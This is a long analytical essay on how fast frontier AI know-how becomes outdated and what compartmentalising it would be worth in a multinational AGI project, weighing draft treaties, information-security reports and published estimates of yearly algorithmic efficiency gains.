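# How fast frontier AI know-how goes out of date, and what protecting it is worth

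## What a departing member takes away, and how to measure its value

Frontier AI know-how is the knowledge people use to build the most capable AI systems. It includes methods, design choices, and experience from both successful and failed attempts. A trained model, by contrast, is a file of numbers called weights, which a developer can lock on a guarded server. Data are stored on disks, and chips are housed in buildings. Some know-how is recorded in code and documents, but much of it is in people's heads and goes with them when they change employers.

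Several groups have proposed that states pool staff, money and computing to build frontier AI together. If a member later left, its engineers would go home with what they had learned. Compartmentalization, which means letting each person see only the knowledge needed for their work, would limit this loss. It would also slow research, because colleagues could no longer freely share what they learn. Whether the protection is worth the slower research depends on the shelf life of know-how, meaning how long a piece of it gives its holder an advantage over those who lack it.

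No published study appears to measure what a departing member would keep, so the evidence has to come from related subjects: the speed of algorithmic progress, the spread of methods between developers, information security and the history of earlier technologies.

### A project with nine founders and no exit clause

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by the research organization Forethought in January 2026, includes a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" that is concrete enough to show where the problem arises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. Intelsat was the body through which the United States and its allies built a global satellite network from 1964.

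The draft names nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders would share 15%. The rest would go to later investors and to countries that keep the rules. Votes would be proportional to equity, and major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. The project would hire one or more companies to do the development. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) without the project's approval.

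Forethought pays much attention to the risk that a member, mainly the United States, defects. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in the territory of other founders, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests doing this with Shamir's Secret Sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a secret into pieces that are useless until enough holders combine them.

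The draft treaty covers know-how in much less detail. It provides only that the project owns all the intellectual property its work produces. It has no clause on withdrawal and no rule for dividing technical knowledge among the members' staff.

If a founder left anyway, its fragment of the weights would be useless without the others, and the remaining founders could switch off the data centres on its territory. The project would still legally own the methods, but the departing member's engineers would remember them. The draft contains a sanction that might apply, since countries that train above the 10^27 threshold without permission would lose all AI-related trade. That would punish only the use of the know-how for training at the largest scale, and the departing member would still have the knowledge.

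The proposal's author describes it as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication, and writes in a footnote to the newsletter edition of having become more hesitant about whether any such project is desirable. Others have continued to argue for the general idea. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with real AI talent but too little computing power to reach the frontier alone. Wan, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, made the case again in August, after Europe had gained access in June to a model with frontier cybersecurity capability and then lost it.

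The designs differ in how freely knowledge would move inside the project. Members of the original Intelsat had free access to all inventions, technical data and information, according to MacAskill and Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Abecassis and colleagues also favour openness. They suggest that members regularly share research findings, and they want the founding agreement to provide for sharing jointly developed industrial secrets, though they allow for looser tiers of participation where national security requires it. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* also raises the possibility of tiered membership, as a way to admit more countries while protecting sensitive technology. Tiers would compartmentalise knowledge only coarsely, by country instead of by task.

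*Article XV* of a draft treaty against developing superintelligence is a model for withdrawal terms, though that is a different kind of agreement. It would let a state leave with twelve months' notice. During that year, the state would have to help the treaty's agency certify that it could not build dangerous systems after leaving, and surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The article does not mention what the state's researchers know. Inspectors can count and remove chips, but they have no comparable procedure for a method that an engineer has learned.

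### What counts as know-how

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND Corporation report on information security, gives the fullest definition of algorithmic insights: new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation, and includes new ways of cleaning data. It excludes model weights, raw datasets, computing resources and general knowledge that is already public, such as backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights during training.

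The boundary between weights and insights is not strict, because anyone who holds a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it. But a stolen weight file gives its holder a working system at once, while an insight can improve every model that the holder trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the preferred ones. A rival who had learned the technique before its publication would have gained no model to deploy, but could have made each later generation of its own models far more usable. A departing member whose share of the weights is locked would be in much the same position, losing the current system but keeping some of the ability to build the next one.

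The report sorts insights by the stage at which they do their work.

- **Training insights** change how developers design a model and train it in the first place. The transformer is the best-known case: an architecture that processes the words of a text in parallel and computes how strongly each bears on the others. The class also includes the scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with more computing, data and model size, and numerical tricks that let chips work with shorter numbers.
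- **Post-training insights** improve a model after that expensive first stage, usually at low cost. Human feedback belongs here, and so does low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added numbers in place of the whole model.
- **Inference insights** make a finished model cheaper or faster to run, or draw better answers out of it. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts text and a large one checks it.

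The classes overlap, since chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning, appears under both post-training and inference. But they matter for what a departing member could do with its knowledge. A better training recipe is of little use to a state without the chips to run it. Post-training methods need much less computing. A state with modest computing could apply them to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and get a stronger system than the public version. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen insight is only as useful as the recipient's computing, data and engineers allow. An American exit from the Forethought project would therefore have very different consequences from a New Zealand one, even if both delegations had learned the same things.

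Insights also vary in size. Some are a few lines of pseudocode, and participants in the RAND workshop said that something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Others are training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code. According to the report, there is no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. This is partly why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization as the central principle of insight security. If the most important ideas are also small enough to remember, guarding documents is not enough, and the project has to limit who learns them.

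Pipeline experience fits the definition less neatly. People who have run large training efforts know which settings make a run collapse and which promising ideas failed. This knowledge is expensive to acquire. Abecassis and colleagues observe that staying at the frontier usually involves multiple training runs, experiments and rapid iteration on failed approaches in every generation of models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, and said that this excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the hardware also served other models and purposes, but they show that the cost of a final run is a poor guide to what a developer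 spends learning how to do it.

### How an insight loses its value

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an insight's shelf life as the time for which it remains "differentially valuable". This depends on whether the insight stays relevant as the field moves on or a better technique replaces it within a few years, and on how long another party takes to discover it independently. They say some innovations confer an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain uniquely valuable for years.

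The holder of a method can lose their advantage because a better method replaces it, which makes it obsolete, or because others rediscover it, in which case it may be as useful as ever. The transformer gives no developer an edge over another today because everyone has it, but it was worth knowing while others did not.

Rediscovery is faster when outsiders can see that a trick exists. The RAND report gives reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer, and contrasts them with a subtle training trick that leaves no trace in the finished product. Replacement depends more on how much research is going on, and who makes the replacement matters a great deal. If the project finds a better method and keeps it secret, the departing member's old method is obsolete inside the project but may still be the best one available anywhere else.

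The range from weeks to years is a judgement rather than a measurement. The report draws on a May 2025 workshop, follow-up with the workshop's 20 expert participants and a targeted literature search. It explicitly does not quantify the damage that the theft of any particular insight would do, and it provides the concept of shelf life without a specific number of months.

### Stale within months, or useful for years

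One argument against compartments is that they protect very little, because AI methods improve so fast that whatever a delegation takes home will be out of date within months. After it leaves, the member hears nothing about newer work, while the project and its competitors carry on. On this view, slowing research every day to guard such short-lived knowledge is not worthwhile, particularly if the project loses part of its lead as a result.

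Nobody appears to have defended this position in print for the specific case of a departing member, but some views come close. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, another RAND report, concludes that export controls and similar tools can buy time but may not deliver permanent containment. But that finding concerns the spread of AI models, and buying time is what a defender of compartments would hope to do. In a forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a commenter thought it would be "hard, if not impossible" to stop a multilateral project's technology from spreading, and saw this as a possible reason to reject such projects. The reply suggested limiting membership, requiring strong security and sharing only some kinds of information. The commenter's pessimism leads to the same practical conclusion as the argument from ageing, but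 on the grounds that compartments fail because secrets get out, whether or not the secrets are out of date.

The opposing view is that the most important knowledge ages slowly. Methods are replaced, but later ones build on a few foundational insights, and a state that learned one of those early would benefit for years. Pipeline experience would last too, because a team that has run one very large training effort knows how to organize the next, even if half the techniques have changed. If so, an open project would give each member the means to become a rival, and it would be reasonable to compartment the research even though that slows it down.

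Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are close to this position. They write that training insights have historically delivered "large, durable gains", and that theft or leakage could compress years of AI progress for an adversary. Abecassis and colleagues support it too, pointing out that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets and seldom on patents, which would be odd if the secrets expired almost at once. They also argue that states behind the frontier face mounting costs, including the cost of repeatedly rebuilding capabilities that the leaders already have. But the first camp could cite the same memo, which reports that some open models nearly match closed ones in certain capabilities with a lag of only three months.

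None of these sources addresses the withdrawal of a member from a joint project. A departing member leaves with trained staff who have used the methods themselves, whereas a thief may get a document without the people who understand it. But the project knows roughly what the member learned and can stop sharing on a known date. Neither the RAND report's concern about theft nor the forum commenter's pessimism about diffusion should be applied to withdrawal without adjusting for these differences.

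Part of the disagreement disappears when the claims are specific. Most insights could go out of date within months while a few last for years, in which case a project could protect those few. The rest of the disagreement is about what "stale" means, and settling that requires a unit of measurement.

### Counting an advantage in computing

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. With a fixed method, more training compute generally yields a more capable model, but a better method reaches the same capability with less. The factor by which the better method reduces the compute needed is its compute-equivalent gain. For example, if an old method needs 9 × 10^25 FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 3 × 10^25, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 3.

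The unit lets us compare very different insights with one another and with chips. A developer with a threefold gain over its rivals can match them with a third of the compute, or use the same amount and get the results of three times as much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, or cut it by roughly a factor of three a year. Frontier training compute also grew about fivefold a year, so effective compute grew about fifteenfold a year.

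Better methods would also make a treaty's compute threshold less effective. If a departing member's methods were three times as efficient as outsiders' methods, it could stay just under a threshold of 10^27 and still train a model that outsiders would need 3 × 10^27 to match. Forethought's draft allows for the general problem by letting the project change the threshold as algorithms improve.

A figure for a departing member's efficiency advantage will tend to understate what its staff know, especially where their knowledge consists of experience. An engineer who knows that an approach will fail saves the expense of trying it, but the compute used in the final run does not reflect that saving. It also does not reflect methods that make a model cheaper to operate.

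### Behind the project, ahead of everyone else

People who call a departing member's knowledge stale may mean that it has fallen behind what the project now knows, or that it is no longer ahead of what outsiders know. Fast progress inside the project leaves the member further behind the project but does not reduce their lead over outsiders. That lead shrinks only when outsiders make progress, including by copying the project.

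An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a member leaves with methods ten times as efficient as the public ones and doesn't improve them. The project's methods become six times as efficient each year and stay secret, while public methods become three times as efficient each year. After twelve months, the member needs six times as much compute as the project to reach the same result. The member's knowledge is badly out of date compared with the project's, but outsiders still need more than three times as much compute as the member. Outsiders catch up only after about 25 months, when the member needs over 40 times the project's compute.

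Which gap matters depends on what the remaining members fear. If they fear that the leaver will overtake the project, rapid internal progress gives real protection, and compartments add less. If they fear that it will become a frontier developer in its own right, or pass its knowledge to some third country, the lead over outsiders matters. The claim that know-how goes stale in months sounds strongest when judged by the project's own pace, but that pace doesn't show how large the second danger is.

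### The head start in months

The lead over outsiders can be turned into time with a short calculation. Let K be the member's efficiency advantage over public methods on the day it leaves, so that outsiders need K times as much training compute for the same result. Let g be the catch-up rate, the factor by which the compute that outsiders need for an already achieved capability falls each year. After t years the remaining advantage is K divided by g^t. It is gone when g^t equals K, which happens at t = ln K / ln g. In months:

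**head start = 12 × ln K / ln g**

If public methods improve threefold a year, a member with a threefold advantage has a head start of twelve months. The table gives the head start for other values. The lowest rate matches the figure in the RAND report, and the others represent higher estimates from the research literature. The values of K are illustrative.

| Catch-up rate per year (g) | Head start if K = 3 | Head start if K = 10 |
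|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 25 months |
| 6 | 7.4 months | 15 months |
| 16 | 4.8 months | 10 months |
| 60 | 3.2 months | 6.7 months |

The same arithmetic can be used to value compartments. If dividing the project's knowledge cut what a departing member takes from a tenfold advantage to a threefold one, it would shorten that member's head start by 13 months at the slowest catch-up rate and by three and a half months at the fastest. A notice period can also shorten the head start. Twelve months' notice, as in *Article XV*, would exhaust a threefold advantage at a catch-up rate of threefold a year, provided that the member received nothing new during the year and could not yet use its knowledge.

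This calculation is an illustration that rests on strong assumptions. It assumes a constant catch-up rate, but real progress may come in jumps, and the publication of one important method could eliminate a head start at once. It also compares only methods and leaves out computing resources. An outsider with three times the member's computing power matches a threefold efficiency advantage on the first day, and a member that has to spend a year building data centres before it can train anything loses a year of its lead.

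The assumption that the member makes no further progress has the opposite effect, and it is probably the least realistic assumption. If the member improved its own methods twofold a year while outsiders improved threefold, a threefold advantage would last about 32 months instead of 12. The member could improve that much without making its own discoveries, because it can read what outsiders publish. If a public improvement works alongside the member's secret method, the member can adopt it and stay ahead until somebody rediscovers the secret or makes it redundant. The table's figure is too low for such secrets, possibly by a lot.

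Within the table, the head start depends more on the catch-up rate than on the size of the advantage, K. Going from K = 3 to K = 10 roughly doubles the head start at any given rate, while going from the slowest rate to the fastest cuts it to little more than a quarter. A threefold advantage gives a lead of a year at the slowest rate and about three months at the fastest.

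## Measured rates of algorithmic efficiency gains

The four catch-up rates in the head-start table, which range from 3 to 60, come from studies that measured different things over different years. Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so researchers measure how much models have improved, estimate how much of the improvement comes from extra training compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the increase in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. The share attributed to better methods therefore contains everything the researchers could not measure separately, including better training data.

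### From a scaling law to a yearly factor

The historical baseline comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. The study covers pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It starts from this scaling law:

**L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

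L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word or word fragment. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data, including E, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the law also links loss to compute.

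The next step adds time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues replace N and D with effective quantities that grow every year after a reference year Y₀, even if the real quantities stay the same:

**N_eff = N × e^(p(Y − Y₀))** and **D_eff = D × e^(q(Y − Y₀))**

A model from 2020 then counts as if it were larger, and had been trained on more text, than a model from 2015 with the same N and D. Fitting the equations to many real models gives values for p and q. Effective parameters double every ln 2 / p years and effective data every ln 2 / q years. Since compute depends on the product of the two, their growth rates add. To take invented numbers, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, so the real compute needed for a fixed loss would halve in the same time. Converting a halving time of T months to a yearly factor of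 2^(12/T) puts all the published estimates on one scale.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two long-established collections of test text, and found the necessary details for 231 of them. They tried about 90 versions of the equations, checking how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3, in line with the threefold rate in the RAND report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rounds the same range to 2 to 6 times a year and attributes it to a 2024 study.

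The interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes that the preferred equations are correct. Pooling the ten best versions gives a similar central figure, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. A 1.5-month figure would mean that efficiency improves by a factor of more than 250 a year. The trend also implies that methods in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less compute than those in 2014 for the same performance, yet no comparison between models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000. The study also cannot measure gains over short periods or from single innovations, and it describes experiments as better suited to measuring those.

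### Estimates for recent models

Few people now judge a language model by how well it predicts Wikipedia articles, and the benchmarks that replaced such tests often become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model a capability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, and assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two. They used no information about dates or compute in this step.

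They then related capability C to training compute F with the equation C = k × ln F + b, where k is how much capability rises with extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe, so that methods could not explain the differences in capability. With k fixed, they calculated b for each leading model and measured how fast b rose. On average, k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, which makes the yearly factor e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

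The weak point is k, which is estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first generation implies a factor of 5 a year, Llama 2 implies 4 and Llama 3.1 implies 20, and the confidence intervals together run from 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. Estimating k from all models with known compute lowers the rate to 2.7, while a plain regression of capability on compute and date raises it to about 20.

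*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a simpler method and gets much higher numbers. MIRI is a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of capability levels, the analysis finds the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and fits a line through them to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. Capability is a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of widely used benchmarks, and the compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall per year. A weighted average, with weights that the author calls subjective, gives about 60-fold.

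The author doesn't take either figure at face value, and expects a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. One capability level in the analysis implies a factor of 30,000. Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried much the same method and obtained values between 2 and 400, with a median of about 10, but put them in an appendix because they considered them unreliable. In their example of what can go wrong, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that one comparison over a year gives a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

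In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running models rather than training them. They combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the best-value models. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and part from competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because anyone can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a factor of about 3 a year. Before these adjustments, the rate varied widely between groups of models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group and only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring.

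A fourth approach separates the methods that everyone shares from those that belong to particular companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first part of that window and the last. The midpoints of the two parts are about 19 months apart, which implies a factor of roughly 3.5 a year. On a mathematics benchmark, shared progress cut the compute needed 11-fold over the window.

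The widest survey of these figures is *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter by Anson Ho, who was lead author on both the 2024 and 2025 studies. His best guess, counting all stages of training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says the guess might change from one day to the next. Later work has mostly reused existing numbers. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3× to 60×. No item added since February to Epoch AI's running list, *AI software progress*, gives a new yearly rate.

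| Estimate | Basis | Yearly factor | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | 8.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running models, 2024–2025 | 3 | Varies strongly with score level | 7.6 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress only, 809 models, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | Higher in mathematics | about 6.6 months |
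| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmarks, models up to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's judgement, all training | 10 | 2–50 | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2–200 around a best guess of 20 | 3.0 to 2.0 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread in measured rates comes from the difference between catching up to an existing capability and advancing the frontier, which means using better methods to get more from the largest training runs. Catching up is easier because the follower knows the goal is attainable, can copy published methods, and can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation).

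In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the choice of measure greatly changes the result even when the models and the benchmark stay the same. Shared progress was about 3.5-fold a year. But the least compute any major developer needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold over the period, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. Over a little more than two years, those falls come to very roughly 6-fold and 50-fold a year. The range from 3 to 60 in the literature could therefore come from differences in measurement rather than mistakes. Tracking the model that used the least compute at each level gives a much steeper decline than tracking the average. It is also more prone to error, since a model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated is likely to be counted as the one that used the least.

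Newer estimates also cover more of the training process. The 2024 study deliberately left out post-training. According to figures Epoch AI collected, early reasoning models alone brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some benchmarks, which would make the estimate of 3 too low for recent years. However, developers publish so little about post-training compute that no estimate captures this stage properly. Reasoning models also reach higher scores partly by doing more computation for each answer, which isn't counted as training compute.

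Better data may account for more of the measured progress than better algorithms. At a gain of 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two models have such similar designs. Developers have meanwhile replaced raw web pages with filtered and artificially generated text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, adds to the effect. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Most of that saving shows up as algorithmic progress because researchers normally count only the compute used to train the small model and leave out the compute used to train the large one.

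Developers can also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would exaggerate the pace. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report results on with benchmarks they don't. Models looked slightly more capable on the reported ones, by about two months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test covered only 19 benchmarks and would not detect tuning that raises scores on both kinds.

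The most serious problem is that the equations above assume a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but some methods save a larger proportion in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper described in Epoch AI's essay, reports experiments comparing a modern transformer with the older LSTM architecture. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The saving keeps growing as developers train larger transformers, and the standard method counts that growth as new algorithmic progress. With this effect accounted for, the experiments imply progress of about 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP, most of it from scaling up a very small number of innovations.

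*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the matter as settled and calls the usual equation misspecified. Ho is more cautious, with good reason. The experiments did not test improvements in data or post-training, and they used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 FLOP is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

Ho also lists statistical objections to his own work. Compute and methods improved at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. One of his models assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any date, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill, who co-authored another estimate of a factor of about 3 a year, has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the rebuttal potentially devastating. He still thinks several-fold progress a year is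 likely, because different estimation methods and individual cases support it. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a standard knowledge test, which suggests a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

The agreement of several estimates on a figure near 3 is weaker evidence than it looks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools the literature, treats the pre-training rate and the rate from *The Price of Progress* as confirming each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, argues that the two rates are similar by coincidence, because the pre-training figure is mostly the scale effect just described, while running costs fall mainly because large models are distilled into small ones. The post also suggests that a guess of about 4 a year by Dario Amodei, the head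 of the AI developer Anthropic, may involve double counting. If a company buys more chips, loses efficiency because they are harder to connect, and then regains it through engineering, it may count the recovery as algorithmic progress and the chips as extra compute.

The post's explanation of Amodei's figure is little more than conjecture, since its author admits having no experience of training language models. The objection to pooling is stronger, because a method can make a finished model cheaper to run without making the next one cheaper to train, so a match between the two rates does not confirm either. The post's own estimate for improvements to the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer itself, is less than tenfold in total since 2018, or about 30% a year.

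The post checks this account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 seven years later at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. It attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering optimizations and 8 to better data. Without the hardware, the gain is a hundredfold, or slightly less than twofold a year. The post's split is a guess, but gains of tenfold or more a year, sustained for seven years, would have produced far larger total savings than this example shows.

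For a departing member, the catch-up figures are more relevant than the pre-training baseline, because outsiders can use any method to reach a capability that already exists. A rate between 3 and 20 seems defensible. The figure of 60 depends heavily on the weighting and on the models trained with the least compute in a small dataset.

### Why an efficiency rate is not a depreciation rate

These rates are the right evidence for some policy questions. *The Closing Window* applies them to compute thresholds, which erode as the whole field progresses. But the yearly rate gives very little information about whether a particular secret has gone stale, because that depends on what has happened to that secret.

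The same measured rate of efficiency gains is compatible with a secret staying valuable for very different lengths of time. Suppose public methods become three times as efficient each year, which could come from one large discovery or from ten improvements of about 12% each. A member then leaves with a single secret that cuts training compute threefold, and it adopts every public improvement it can. Its advantage would last two months if outsiders rediscovered the secret at that point, three years if a new public method then made it redundant, and indefinitely if neither happened.

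The head-start formula assumes that a member stops improving on the day it leaves. If the member keeps up with public research, its advantage depends on how soon others find or replace each secret it holds, and an average can be badly misleading. For example, a member might leave with three secrets, each worth a factor of 2, which outsiders discover after 3, 12 and 60 months. Its advantage starts at 8, drops to 4 after three months and to 2 after a year, and then stays at 2 for another four years. With a catch-up rate of 3, the head-start formula would give 23 months, which is too long for the first two secrets and far too short for the third. The average also would not help a project that could protect only one of the secrets decide which to choose.

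Scale effects can even make an old insight more valuable while the field advances. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical world that switches to transformers in 2018 and makes no further algorithmic changes, but trains ever larger models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage grows tenfold with scale, the standard method will show a tenfold algorithmic improvement over those years. If only one state had the transformer, its lead would have grown over the same period, so treating the measured rate as depreciation would wrongly imply that the transformer had lost value.

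By contrast, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues expect some innovations, such as particular hyperparameter settings (choices engineers make before a training run), to lose their usefulness as models grow. A departing member could find that settings learned on one generation of models don't suit the next, even if outsiders haven't discovered them.

The datasets behind these estimates also lean towards models whose makers publish details. To be included, a model needs a public benchmark score, a release date and a figure for its training compute, which many leading developers no longer disclose. The estimate from *The Price of Progress* comes from open-weight models, as does the crucial k in the estimate of 6 a year. A method that a company keeps secret affects the measured rate only if the company releases models that use it and someone can estimate their training compute. A secret method could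 therefore keep its full value for years without affecting the measured trend.

The best evidence that private methods matter comes from Mertens and colleagues. After accounting for compute and release date, they found that some developers are up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others, far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress over the whole study period. This is evidence against the idea that every useful method soon becomes common property, though it doesn't disprove it. The analysis gives each developer one fixed level of efficiency, so it cannot show how long any particular advantage lasted. The differences also include better data and the use of stronger models as teachers, neither of which an engineer can simply take when leaving. DeepSeek is estimated to be only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers and Microsoft 60 times, a difference that would be hard to explain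 by know-how alone.

The same work casts doubt on treating a departing member's advantage as a single number. Within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range are about 41 times as compute-efficient as those near the bottom, even after adjusting for release date. Some of that gap is due to specialization and some is probably chance. A team that leaves with all of a good developer's methods might still produce a model well below that developer's best. At the frontier, compute explains 80 to 90% of performance, which limits how much know-how could help a state with few chips. Private methods made the most difference in smaller models that reach moderate performance with little compute.

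Distillation further complicates the comparison because it lets outsiders reproduce a capability quickly without learning the method behind it. Ho notes that a distilled model gets its advantage from a larger existing model, and that the technique would not help a developer go beyond what its best existing model can do with the same compute. A departing member could therefore lose its advantage quickly if it only wanted to match known capabilities, but keep it for much longer if it wanted to build something new. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model's outputs, and MIRI's rates cover years when anyone could query most of the leading models. If the joint project kept its best models internal, outsiders would have to match them without distillation, and a rate of 16 or 60 would probably overstate how fast they could catch up.

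## How soon outsiders reach the same methods

A joint project could lose its secrets even if no member leaves. Outsiders can read what it publishes, discover the same method themselves, talk to or hire its staff, work out how a released product achieves its results, or train their own model on that product's outputs. Compartments can protect a secret method only until outsiders learn it in one of these ways.

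A project fully controls only what it publishes. Developers of open-weight models reveal a good deal about their training methods when they release a model, but they hold back some details, such as the mixture of training data. Buck and Anders point this out in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Buck, who drafted the post, adds that he often hears gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and that researchers occasionally tell him things that seem like leaks of important commercial secrets.

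Engineers traded know-how in this way long before AI. Von Hippel explains in *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) that they rarely find specialized know-how in publications, so they must develop it themselves or ask someone who has it. The people most likely to have it often work for competitors.

Staff also carry methods from one employer to another. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with little computing power can compete, Anson Ho gives the example of researchers moving from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, though he adds that researchers move in the other direction too. The richest companies can attract researchers more easily. Ho estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A joint project that paid its engineers like civil servants could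 steadily lose know-how to private companies even if every member state stayed in the project.

### Reasoning models before and after o1

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its reasoning leads to a good result. OpenAI had begun work of this kind, under the name Q*, by November 2023. It released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. OpenAI therefore kept the advance to itself for about ten months, and DeepSeek released a comparable model a little over four months after o1-preview.

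No competitor released a reasoning model during those ten months. After o1 appeared, several did so within months, some using much less compute. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and they speculatively guess that o1 took ten times as much. Ho suggests a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough convinces others that they can do it too, so they put serious effort into copying it.

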